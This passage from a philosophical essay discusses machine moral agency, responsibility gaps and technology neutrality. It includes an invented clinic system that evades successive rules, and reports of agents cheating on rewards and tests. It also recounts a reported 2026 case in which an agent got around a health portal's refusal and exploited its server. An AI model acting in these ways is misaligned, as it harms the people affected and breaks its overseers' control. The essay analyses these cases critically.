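A machine could have every capacity that moral agency requires without being much like us. Semler argues that a machine could be a fully responsible moral agent and still be unable to play certain roles in the moral community because it was not conscious. For example, it might be unable to forgive people, if forgiving them involves ceasing to resent them. A machine that had never resented anyone could drop its complaint against someone, but that may not be forgiveness.

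Calling a machine an incomplete moral agent does not imply that anyone ought to complete it. A lift, for example, has no moral capacities and does not need any. Which moral capacities a machine needs depends on the goals it pursues and what it can do to achieve them.

### Strong goals and weak moral understanding

A system can be good at pursuing goals with very little moral understanding, as a chess program already is. Véliz cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, we cannot assume that a machine will come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent.

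But the thesis is about what a system wants, not what it understands. A system could understand that something is wrong and do it anyway, like the imagined villain with an artificial conscience in the MACHIAVELLI games. So a system may fall short either because it does not recognise a moral reason or because it recognises the reason but gives it no weight.

Weak moral understanding matters much more in a system that pursues a goal effectively. In an invented case, a clinic asks a system to reduce missed appointments. The system finds that poor patients miss more because they cannot always get time off work, so it starts offering them fewer appointments. The manager notices and forbids it to use patients' incomes. It uses their postcodes instead, and when she forbids that, it uses how far they have to travel by bus. It obeys each new rule, but poor patients are still offered fewer appointments.

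A system with equally little moral understanding but no goal would be much easier to correct. If the clinic had used a fixed formula that included income, the manager could have deleted it and nothing would have replaced it. The results might still have been unfair, but they would not have become unfair in a new way each time she intervened.

A capable system that understood the manager's reason would also cause less trouble. It would recognise that she objected to turning poor people away, not to a particular column in the data, and would avoid using postcodes and bus journeys without being told. It might also suggest evening appointments. A system that understood the reason but pursued no goals could point out the unfairness to the manager, though it would not act to correct it.

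The combination is worse than either feature alone because people rely on one another to understand what rules are for. Nobody can list every unacceptable way for a receptionist to keep the waiting room quiet. We don't have to, because she knows without being told that she shouldn't lock the door. A system that lacks this understanding needs a rule for every such case, and the better it is at reaching its goal, the more cases it will find that no rule covers.

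The clinic could test how much its system understands by giving it the reason instead of another rule. If the manager tells it only that poor patients need a doctor as much as anyone else, and the system then stops using postcodes and bus journeys as well as incomes, it has at least worked out what follows from the reason. She could also give a copy of the system a silly reason, such as that patients whose names begin with B deserve more appointments. If the copy followed that just as readily, it would be responding to her authority rather than to the quality of the reason.

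A system that passed this test and also behaved well when the manager was not watching would be good enough for many practical purposes. Véliz would object that it still did not care about anybody. But the patients need appointments, and a system that reliably acted on the right reasons would provide them even if it felt nothing.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* concludes that we should avoid building systems that are agents in the engineers' sense but have no capacity for moral autonomy. One way to do this is to give a system few goals of its own and few ways to act on the world, as in the "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and his colleagues, which would still be as intelligent as possible. The other way is to give the system more moral understanding. This is harder to check, because a system that understood morality but gave it no weight could use that understanding to tell people what they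 wanted to hear. For a clinic, it would be safer to let the system predict which patients are likely to miss their appointments and let the manager decide what to do about them.

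## Who is responsible when a system acts against its operator's intentions?

If a clinic manager lets a system decide who gets an appointment, and it turns poor patients away by a method she never imagined, those patients will want somebody to answer for it, but on most accounts of moral agency the system can't. The manager may say that she had forbidden this, and the engineers may say that the system learned the method after they had finished their work, and they could all be telling the truth. A responsibility gap is a machine-caused harm for which no person seems fairly responsible, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any.

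### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who begins with ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual tells the operator what a machine will do and so gives her control over it, and responsibility passes to her along with the control. Matthias thinks that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

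1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of the things it does.
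4. So nobody is responsible for those things, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns how people move around a tall office building. It has to keep learning because events such as a week-long conference on the 34th floor change where people want to go. It learns by trial and error, so it will sometimes make mistakes. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

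The argument moves too quickly from the second step to the third. The lift's manufacturer can predict that it will sometimes strand people, even if he cannot predict that it will strand this man on this day. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not rule out errors. But suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking somebody over on any given day. The company can expect an accident about every ten days, so it could hardly claim that the accidents were unforeseeable, even though it can't predict who will be hurt or when.

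Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it leads to the most persuasive reply to him.

### Choosing to take the risk

One answer is that people who choose to use an unpredictable machine are responsible for that choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she knew that a seizure might cause an accident and decided to drive anyway. Similarly, an officer who gives a child soldier a gun cannot control what the child does with it, yet most people would hold him responsible if the child killed civilians.

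The chapter concludes that people can be responsible without control if they helped to cause the harm, could weigh the decision, and knew or should have known what might go wrong. This seems right about the officer, but it is too strict if it means that anyone who knowingly takes a risk deserves blame for the result. Suppose the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her to drive. She still knew there was some risk, as every driver does, but few people would blame her. The reply shows that lack of control is not an excuse in itself, but blame also depends on how large the risk was, what justified it, and what precautions the person took.

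The chapter also treats the user as the most obvious culprit, including when the user is the occupant of a self-driving car. This is doubtful, because the occupant may know only what the manufacturer has told her, while the manufacturer has the test results.

It accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a learning lift settles on a speed that makes an old wall next door vibrate and crack, which no engineer had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody is to blame. But an ordinary lift with a fixed speed could crack the wall too, so such gaps are not limited to machines that learn.

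Not knowing who is responsible is also easy to confuse with a responsibility gap, where nobody is. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. It was hard to divide the responsibility among the people involved, but that did not mean nobody was responsible. Many people also contribute to an AI system, so failing to find a culprit is weak evidence that there isn't one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that we should replace it with two more precise ones, one about knowledge and the other about control.

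### Would a gap matter?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can include new kinds of technological entity. Ways of holding someone responsible include judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing a penalty. It makes no sense to resent a lift, but the executive can ask the building's manager why she chose it and insist that the engineers retrain it.

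This shows that people need not be helpless when a machine does harm. But retraining the lift does not help someone looking for a person who deserves blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute to an older question about how much importance theories of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment.

By contrast, the philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but denies that we need to worry much about them. Champagne (2025) describes and attacks this view in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. According to Königs, a careless or malicious engineer is to blame however autonomous her machine is. A gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and people still have a reason to take care, because they will be to blame if they don't.

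Champagne thinks this position contradicts itself. He says responsibility is good, so a gap in it must be a problem, just as a calamity must bother somebody. But the absence of a responsible person is bad only if there ought to be one. In one of Matthias's own examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a slow radio signal. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost.

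Champagne also argues that Königs underestimates autonomy. If a truly autonomous robot began murdering people, he says, it would make no difference whether the Taliban or Disney had built it, because its makers would have no say in its decisions. This is hard to believe of any machine that learns from training. OpenAI found that its agents cheated more as training rewarded cheating, so the people who choose the training influence a system's actions even if they do not choose each one. Champagne himself suggests that people should refuse to release autonomous robots, or that companies should publicly accept the consequences beforehand. Both proposals make sense only if people can be held responsible for the decision to release the robots.

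Königs's position has a more practical weakness. An engineer who would be to blame for carelessness may still feel little pressure to be careful if nobody could prove she was careless. The problem then is a lack of evidence, which the law has ways of dealing with.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, and perhaps an apology.

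Kiener says that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. A driver who causes harm despite taking every precaution can therefore be answerable without being to blame. He owes an explanation, whereas under strict liability, a legal rule, he could have to pay or face punishment even if he took due care.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, so Dan's involvement does not reduce Carol's responsibility. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) similarly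 thinks that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm.

When many people are answerable for what a system does, it is much harder for all of them to avoid answering for the harm. But a hundred engineers might each truthfully tell a victim's family that they did their best, and the family might still not know what went wrong. Kiener accepts that it is difficult to deal with so many answerable people. A company could make this easier by naming someone, before it releases a system, who has to find out what happened and explain it.

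### "The machine decided" and "it's only a tool"

Calling machines agents may draw attention away from the people responsible, as Pitt, Peterson and Spahn feared. Alexis Fritz and colleagues argued in 2020 that only human beings should count as moral agents, partly because this keeps human responsibility distinct from what a computer causes. A company trying to avoid blame could use Floridi and Sanders's claim that a machine can be accountable without being responsible.

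But a company can also use neutrality as an excuse, as Heyndels feared. If a program is only a tool, its designers can blame its users for whatever goes wrong.

Neither excuse works if we ask three questions separately:

- What caused the harm?
- Who was at fault, either because they intended it or because they took too little care?
- Who is liable, meaning who has to pay for the harm or put it right?

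The questions of what caused an injury, who is at fault and who must pay can all have different answers. Suppose a dog breaks a sound lead and bites a postman. The dog caused the injury, and its owner may not be at fault, but the law may still make her pay.

"The machine decided" at most answers the question about causes. It would not clear the machine's makers even if the machine were a full moral agent. A firm that sends out a driver it knows to be drunk is at fault even though the driver is a moral agent. "It's only a tool" implies that the machine is not at fault, but not that its makers are blameless. Faulty brakes are as passive as a hammer, yet a manufacturer who knowingly sells them is to blame for the crash they cause. Peterson and Spahn's version of neutrality does not excuse designers, since it treats them as the active party.

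The word "agent" may still make people blame companies less. Researchers could test this by giving readers two reports of the same incident, one saying that an AI agent broke into a website and the other that a company's software did, and asking them who was to blame. If the answers differed, journalists would have a good reason to choose their words carefully, but the difference would not show that the company was any less at fault.

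### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal refused the agent's request and the agent got around the refusal.

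OpenAI later explained that the agent had, without a password, made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government said the portal held only aggregated statistics.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
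|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |

The breach had several causes, so saying that the agent did it is true but incomplete. The agent found and used the weakness, OpenAI had set the agent to work without the usual safeguards, and Services Australia had left the weakness in place.

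Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". If so, the company did not break in deliberately, but it may still be at fault for carelessness, depending on whether it should have expected an agent that could not find an answer to try to force its way in. The cheating that METR found in February and March 2026 suggests that this kind of behaviour was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted an attack on this portal. Any warning signs that Axios reported from before the attack on Hugging Face would also count against the company if they came before 19 June.

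Services Australia may also have been at fault. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach. But a failure by the agency would not excuse OpenAI's.

The delay in telling the government is a separate question of fault, and the agent can't be blamed for it. For up to 54 days OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which it found in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One can ask whether it should have watched more closely, but billions of runs are a lot to check. Its security team then knew for at least 29 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where it lay unread for almost 36 hours. The government was also slow, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email.

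People decided when and where to send that email. They may have had good reasons, such as wanting to check the facts first, but there is no responsibility gap. Matthias's argument is about machine behaviour that nobody can predict, and it does not cover what people do once they find out about it.

Liability for the breach depends on the law and the harm done. There is no sign that anyone's medical records leaked, so the main cost may be investigating the breach and repairing the portal. A court could make OpenAI pay some of this cost without finding that the company meant any harm.

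### What the law asks

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, set by the law AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The law alone does not make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that somebody else was partly at fault. If Australia sued OpenAI under Californian law, the company could not use its agent's autonomy as a defence. It could still point to the weakness in the portal, and Australia would have to establish a legal ground for its claim.

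Under AB 316, therefore, losing control of an autonomous system is not a defence in itself, but being unable to foresee the harm may be, much as in the example of the driver with epilepsy.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further because it can make a manufacturer pay even if the manufacturer was not at fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive partly answers the worry that nobody could prove an engineer careless, since the claimant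 does not need to prove carelessness.

The directive would not have helped in the Medicare case, even if the portal had been in Europe. The breach happened too early for the directive to apply, OpenAI was using the agent internally, and only natural persons, not government agencies, can claim compensation.

It fits Matthias's robot dog much better. Suppose a company sells the dog in France in 2027, and it learns to gallop and injures a child. A court judging whether the dog was defective has to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The company could not avoid liability simply by saying that the dog had taught itself to gallop.

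It would have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence is unlikely to cover a collision between a running robot and a small child, since anyone can foresee it. It would be more useful to the maker of the lift that cracked the wall, if the owner of the house next door sued and no engineer could have known that the lift might do that.

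## How does non-neutrality differ from moral nihilism?

Moral nihilists think that nothing is really right or wrong, so on their view a company does no wrong even if it knowingly sells a dangerous robot. A court could still make the company pay for a child's injury without settling whether nihilism is true. Most people who deny that technology is neutral believe nearly the opposite of nihilism, since they want to make moral judgements about artefacts as well as people. The two positions are easy to confuse because "nihilism" can refer to at least four views about technology.

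Suppose a company sells a phone game that keeps children playing past midnight:

- A moral nihilist says that the company has done nothing wrong, because nothing is right or wrong.
- A believer in neutrality such as Pitt says that the company may have done wrong, but that the game itself has no moral value, good or bad.
- A designer who practises what the Consilience Project calls "nihilistic design" never asks what the game does to children.
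- A critic who thinks that technology drains values from human life says that the children are losing the ability to care about anything better.

Only the moral nihilist denies that wrongdoing exists. The designer may believe in it but not think about it at work, and the critic clearly thinks the children had something worth keeping.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

Moral nihilism usually takes the form of error theory, a name from J. L. Mackie's 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) compares error theorists to atheists. An atheist thinks people who say "God exists" are trying to state a truth but failing, and an error theorist thinks the same about people who say stealing is wrong.

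Mackie's best-known argument is the argument from queerness, meaning strangeness. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out the usual version roughly like this:

1. If there were moral obligations, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. Therefore there are no moral obligations.

On one common reading, something is objectively prescriptive if it gives people a reason to act regardless of what they want. The advice to leave at half past eight to catch the nine o'clock train stops applying if you decide to stay at home, but "Don't torture people" still applies to someone who enjoys torture.

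According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie objected to requirements that would apply to us whatever we want, even if no human institution supported them. He thought they would be unlike anything else in the universe and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. He did not object to requirements that depend on institutions. For example, a chess player has to move her bishop diagonally even if she would rather not, but only because people have established the rules of chess.

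One reply to the argument is that its first premise is false, because moral obligations might depend on human practices and still be real. Another is that its second premise rules out too much. If an engineer has strong evidence that a bridge is unsafe, she ought to believe that it is, even if she would rather not. An error theorist could say that this is only a rule of engineering, like a rule of chess. But then it is hard to say why anyone outside the relevant institution ought to believe error theory, however good the argument for it.

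Berker argues that Mackie was not a moral nihilist. By Berker's count, Mackie describes his main thesis forty-six times as the claim that there are no objective values, but he never says that there are no moral values. Mackie also spends several chapters working out which moral theory to adopt, which would be strange if he thought that nothing was right or wrong. Berker concludes that Mackie believed in moral values but thought that people make them. On that reading, an unjust bridge would be no more mysterious than an illegal one, since people make both moral values and laws.

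Even if Berker is right about Mackie, the view now called error theory has other defenders. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, lists Joyce, Olson and Streumer among them.

### What error theory implies about artefacts

If error theory is true, every artefact is morally neutral, because nothing is morally good or bad. Even a gas chamber is neutral. But this neutrality is trivial, since the people who built the gas chamber are neutral too. It doesn't help someone who defends guns by blaming murderers, because an error theorist doesn't think murderers do anything wrong either.

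Neutrality does not imply error theory. Pitt thinks that people have values, but an error theorist can agree, since values in Pitt's sense are only endorsements. Pitt differs from the error theorist mainly in thinking that we can morally assess people and what they do.

However, one of Pitt's arguments brings him close to moral nihilism. He asks what colour the values in a bridge are and how much they weigh. We could ask the same about the wrongness of a murder. A pathologist can measure the wound and weigh the knife, but she cannot measure the wrongness. If failing to find values by measurement shows that bridges cannot be unjust, it also seems to show that murders cannot be wrong. Pitt could answer that a murder is wrong because of the murderer's intention or the victim's loss, neither of which has a colour. But then he has accepted that we can find out whether something has a moral property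 without physically measuring it, and he needs another reason to exclude bridges.

Whether non-neutrality requires moral truths depends on what "value" means. Berker points out that the word can refer to what people ought to value or to what they do value. For example, someone might say that the benches with high bars between the seats are cruel, which can be true only if some things really are cruel and cruelty is bad. Someone might instead say that the benches serve the council's wish to keep homeless people away, which could be true even if nothing is good or bad.

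An error theorist can therefore accept non-neutrality about the values people hold. Mackie himself accepts, in a passage reproduced on the quotations page *J. L. Mackie*, that people's valuing could continue unchanged whether or not there are objective values. Similarly, an atheist visiting a cathedral can explain how its design expresses Christian belief without thinking that the belief is true.

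An error theorist who cares about homeless people can campaign to have the bars removed, but he cannot consistently say that the council is morally obliged to remove them. Anyone who says that, or who calls an artefact morally good or bad, must assume that there are moral truths.

The claims that artefacts influence conduct and that some of them pursue goals don't depend on moral truths either. Even if nothing were right or wrong, a new fishing net could lead to overfishing and a chess program could try to win.

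### Nihilistic design

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, uses "nihilistic design" for design that ignores or plays down values. It contrasts this with two older approaches. Naively optimistic designers assumed that technology was good, and "luddite" designers assumed that it was bad and tried to reverse it. The Consilience Project thinks that nihilistic design has since become the dominant approach, and that it rests on a belief in neutrality. Its argument goes roughly like this:

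1. Technologies change what people value, often in ways that nobody intended.
2. Designers commonly believe that a technology has only the values people give it.
3. So they leave it to users to act well, and ignore how their products change people's values.
4. This neglect damages minds, relationships and cultures.

The Consilience Project gives the example of the bathroom scale, which gave people an exact daily measure of their weight. Many came to treat that number as a measure of their health, although blood pressure and blood chemistry are better ones. The Project adds that anorexia is more common where scales are easier to obtain. This correlation does not show that scales cause anorexia, since richer places may have both more scales and more doctors to diagnose the illness. But people plausibly pay more attention to something once they can easily measure it, so the example still supports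 the first step.

The third step does not follow from the second, because people who think technology is neutral still judge what designers do. If the company chose to reward children for playing past midnight, Pitt can blame the company for that choice while denying that the game contains a value.

The Consilience Project also connects nihilistic design with the idea that values are social and not physical. But money is social too, and a company that ignored it would go bankrupt. A designer who thinks values exist only in people's minds still has good reason to ask how her product will affect the way people think.

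Rejecting neutrality would not make designers care, either. The designer of a slot machine may know exactly how its lights and near misses affect gamblers, agree that the machine embodies greed, and still build it. His attitude would be more ruthless than nihilistic, since he takes people's values seriously as a way to make money.

Belief in neutrality could still make designers careless in practice. People often draw conclusions that do not follow, and it is convenient to think that harm is the user's problem. Researchers could test this by giving one group of engineers a defence of neutrality and another a criticism of it, asking both to plan the same app, and comparing how many possible harms each group looked for. The Consilience Project offers no evidence of this kind.

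### Axiological design

As a remedy, the Consilience Project proposes "axiological design", named after axiology, the study of value. Designers would treat a product's effects on people's minds and societies as part of the specification from the start, and ethics would guide the engineering. They would also study groups of technologies that depend on one another. A smartphone's effects, for example, come partly from its apps, its network and the cameras of everyone nearby. Considerations such as sanity, dignity and justice would limit what designers could build.

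Someone who believes technology is neutral could adopt most of this programme. She would describe it as finding out what people will do with a product and how the product will change them, without saying that it contains values. The case for axiological design therefore does not depend on the metaphysics of artefacts.

A more serious difficulty is that the Consilience Project describes many of the effects as unpredictable. It says the people who first built ploughs could not have known that ploughs would change warfare and religion. Designers cannot include an effect in a specification if they don't foresee it, but they can watch for it afterwards and change the product when it appears. This is practical for a game that a company can update overnight, but much less practical for a plough.

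Designers would also have to decide which values to protect. Suppose a phone company concludes that families should talk at dinner, so it makes its phones block calls between six and eight. This may please many parents, but it cuts off a father who works abroad and calls his children at that time. The Consilience Project wants designers to engage constructively with such disagreements, but leaves the methods to be worked out.

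If designers only want to serve the values that people hold, they can ask the father and the other parents what they want. If their answers conflict, or if some people want something cruel, asking will not be enough, and the designers will have to judge which values deserve more weight.

### A system without morals is not thereby neutral

A system with no moral values can destroy something valuable without being designed to harm it, so its lack of values does not make it neutral. The imagined delivery system harmed the street because its instructions gave no weight to the street.

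Suppose a library has 10,000 books and has to discard 1,000 of them. Two hundred of the books are the last copies in the country, and hardly anyone borrows them. If the librarian drew lots, she would lose about 20 of these. Instead, she uses a program that keeps the books that will be borrowed most. If all the last copies are among the 1,000 least popular books, the program discards every one of them. Neither method takes rarity into account, but the program discards ten times as many last copies because it selects for popularity and those books are unpopular.

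A value can also decline because a technology makes it unnecessary. The Consilience Project observes that satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction, though nobody designed it to. Drivers who no longer need to remember routes have less reason to value that ability.

A defender of neutrality can reply that these are only bad effects, and that a flood, which has no values, would also destroy rare books. This is a fair reply if neutrality means that artefacts contain no moral values. But many people would expect a neutral system to treat all books alike, and the reply does not show that the program does so.

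The library program is not a moral nihilist either, because moral nihilism is a belief about morality and the program has no beliefs about morality. A nihilist might still be fond of old books, and so might make a better librarian than the program.

### Does technology drain values from human life?

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger says that technology has the most power over people when they regard it as neutral. He accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks this definition misses how modern technology changes the way everything else appears to us.

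Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant turns the river into a supplier of water power, whereas the old wooden bridge that joined its banks for centuries left it a river. He calls things that appear in this way "standing-reserve", meaning they are on call for further use. He grants that the Rhine may still be a river in the landscape, but only as something the holiday industry provides for tour groups. He fears that people will come to see themselves in the same way, and gives the phrase "human resources" as a sign of this. He calls this way of revealing the world "enframing". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains it as the world appearing to us as a collection of problems that need efficient solutions.

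Heidegger's contrast between old and modern technology is less sharp than he suggests. He says that a windmill does not store the wind's energy, but watermills often had ponds that stored water so that millers could grind when they liked. It is also hard to know what would count as evidence against him. An engineer at the power plant on the Rhine might spend her Sundays walking beside the river because she loves it, but Heidegger could say that even her walk treats the river as a resource for relaxation.

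Nolen Gertz makes a more concrete complaint in his 2018 book *Nihilism and Technology*. According to Sullins, in *Nihilism and Technology*, a review of the book, Gertz follows Nietzsche in thinking that traditional values had already lost their hold by the nineteenth century. He argues that people now use technology to avoid facing this, in five ways:

- "Techno-hypnosis" is losing oneself in a screen, for example by watching a whole series in one night.
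- "Data-driven activity" is letting devices such as fitness watches direct what one does.
- "Pleasure economics" includes the pleasure of feeling like a rich patron after giving a little money online.
- "Herd networking" is following the crowd on social media.
- "Orgies of clicking" are outbursts of online rage.

Gertz thinks that life had already lost its values, and that technology helps people ignore the loss. He calls this passive nihilism, and hopes it will lead to an active nihilism in which people ask whether they know what a "better" human being would be.

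Scalambrino (2018), in *Reviewing Nolen Gertz's Nihilism and Technology*, objects to Gertz's account of nihilism as roughly the attitude "Who cares?" Nietzsche called Christianity nihilistic, and he could hardly have meant that Christians care about nothing. Scalambrino thinks that, for Nietzsche, moralising leads to nihilism because it measures the world against a better one that does not exist. By that definition, Gertz himself becomes a nihilist when he denounces technology.

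Neither sense of the word is error theory. Someone who sees a robbery, knows that it is wrong and goes back to his phone has a "Who cares?" attitude, but he doesn't reject morality. And an error theorist may care passionately about many things.

Complaints like Heidegger's and Gertz's can be descriptions or criticisms. An error theorist, who thinks nothing is good or bad, can accept the description that people care less about rivers or friendship than they used to. But calling this a loss usually requires thinking that rivers and friendship deserve to be cared about, whatever people happen to value, and that does not fit easily with error theory.

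| Position | Is anything right or wrong? | Do people hold values? | Do artefacts carry values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory | No | Yes | No moral goodness or badness, but perhaps values that people hold |
| Pitt's neutrality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nihilistic design | Leaves this open | Yes | Designers act as if they do not |
| Heidegger's and Gertz's complaints | Not stated, but they assume that something is worth keeping | Yes, but technology may weaken or distract from them | Not their main question, though both deny that technology is innocent |
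| Non-neutrality about the values people hold | Leaves this open | Yes | Yes |
| Non-neutrality about moral goodness | Yes | Yes | Yes, and some artefacts are good or bad |

### Non-neutral does not mean bad

In 1986 the historian Melvin Kranzberg published six laws of technology, the first of which is "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." This sounds like a contradiction, since something neither good nor bad would seem to be neutral. In his part of Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), which covers this law, Eric Schatzberg calls it gnomic and finds Kranzberg's own discussion of it hardly clear.

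The Frailest Thing's *Kranzberg's Six Laws of Technology, a Metaphor, and a Story* quotes Kranzberg's explanation that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purposes, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances. The law then makes sense if it means that technology is not always good or always bad, but always makes some difference. The Consilience Project gives the example of the internet, which many people expected to spread power widely. In China it has helped to centralise political control, while in America a few large companies handle most of the data.

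Read this way, Kranzberg's law is mainly a claim about influence, and Pitt could accept it. It is weaker than Floridi's view that every artefact carries values that pull towards good and evil.

Technology can also be non-neutral without bad intentions. The Frailest Thing's *Technology Is Not Neutral* objects that critics concentrate on social media companies that set out to make their products compulsive. Someone who believes technology is neutral can easily explain those cases by saying that the designers, rather than the users, put it to harmful use. It is harder for them to explain well-meant designs that still shape people's characters, sometimes for the better, as when a hearing aid makes a lonely man more sociable.

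### Non-neutral does not mean beyond control

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A person can deny that technology is neutral without being a determinist, though people sometimes assume otherwise. The French thinker Jacques Ellul called technical development "neither good, bad, nor neutral", which is almost identical to Kranzberg's wording. But according to an Aberystwyth University guide to determinism, Ellul held that technology has its own effects however people use it. Kranzberg thought that its results depend on the circumstances.

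The guide describes other combinations of views on neutrality and control. Neil Postman, an American critic of television, denied neutrality and thought that a technology's structure largely determines its uses. The historian Carroll Pursell also denied neutrality, because tools commit people to particular ways of dividing power, but he still regarded technology as something some people use against others. Michael Shallis, by contrast, argued that belief in neutrality goes with determinism. An engineer who thinks a new weapon is harmless in itself may see no reason not to build it, and may add that somebody else will if he doesn't. So we can't infer from a person's view about neutrality whether she thinks technology is under control.

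Heidegger is harder to classify. Sullins groups him with Ellul as someone who thought technology resists or is beyond human control. Heidegger does say that people do not control how the world reveals itself to them. But he also says that this is "never a fate that compels", and he rejects both pressing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work.

A technology can strongly influence what people do without being impossible to resist. A speed bump slows most drivers, but the council that installed it can remove it. The Consilience Project also thinks that technologies and values develop together and that neither determines the other, although it adds that people can be practically forced to use a new technology. If a school sends all its messages through an app, a mother without a smartphone will miss the news that the school is closing early, so she more or less has to buy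 one. She can't change this by herself, but the school could go back to sending letters.
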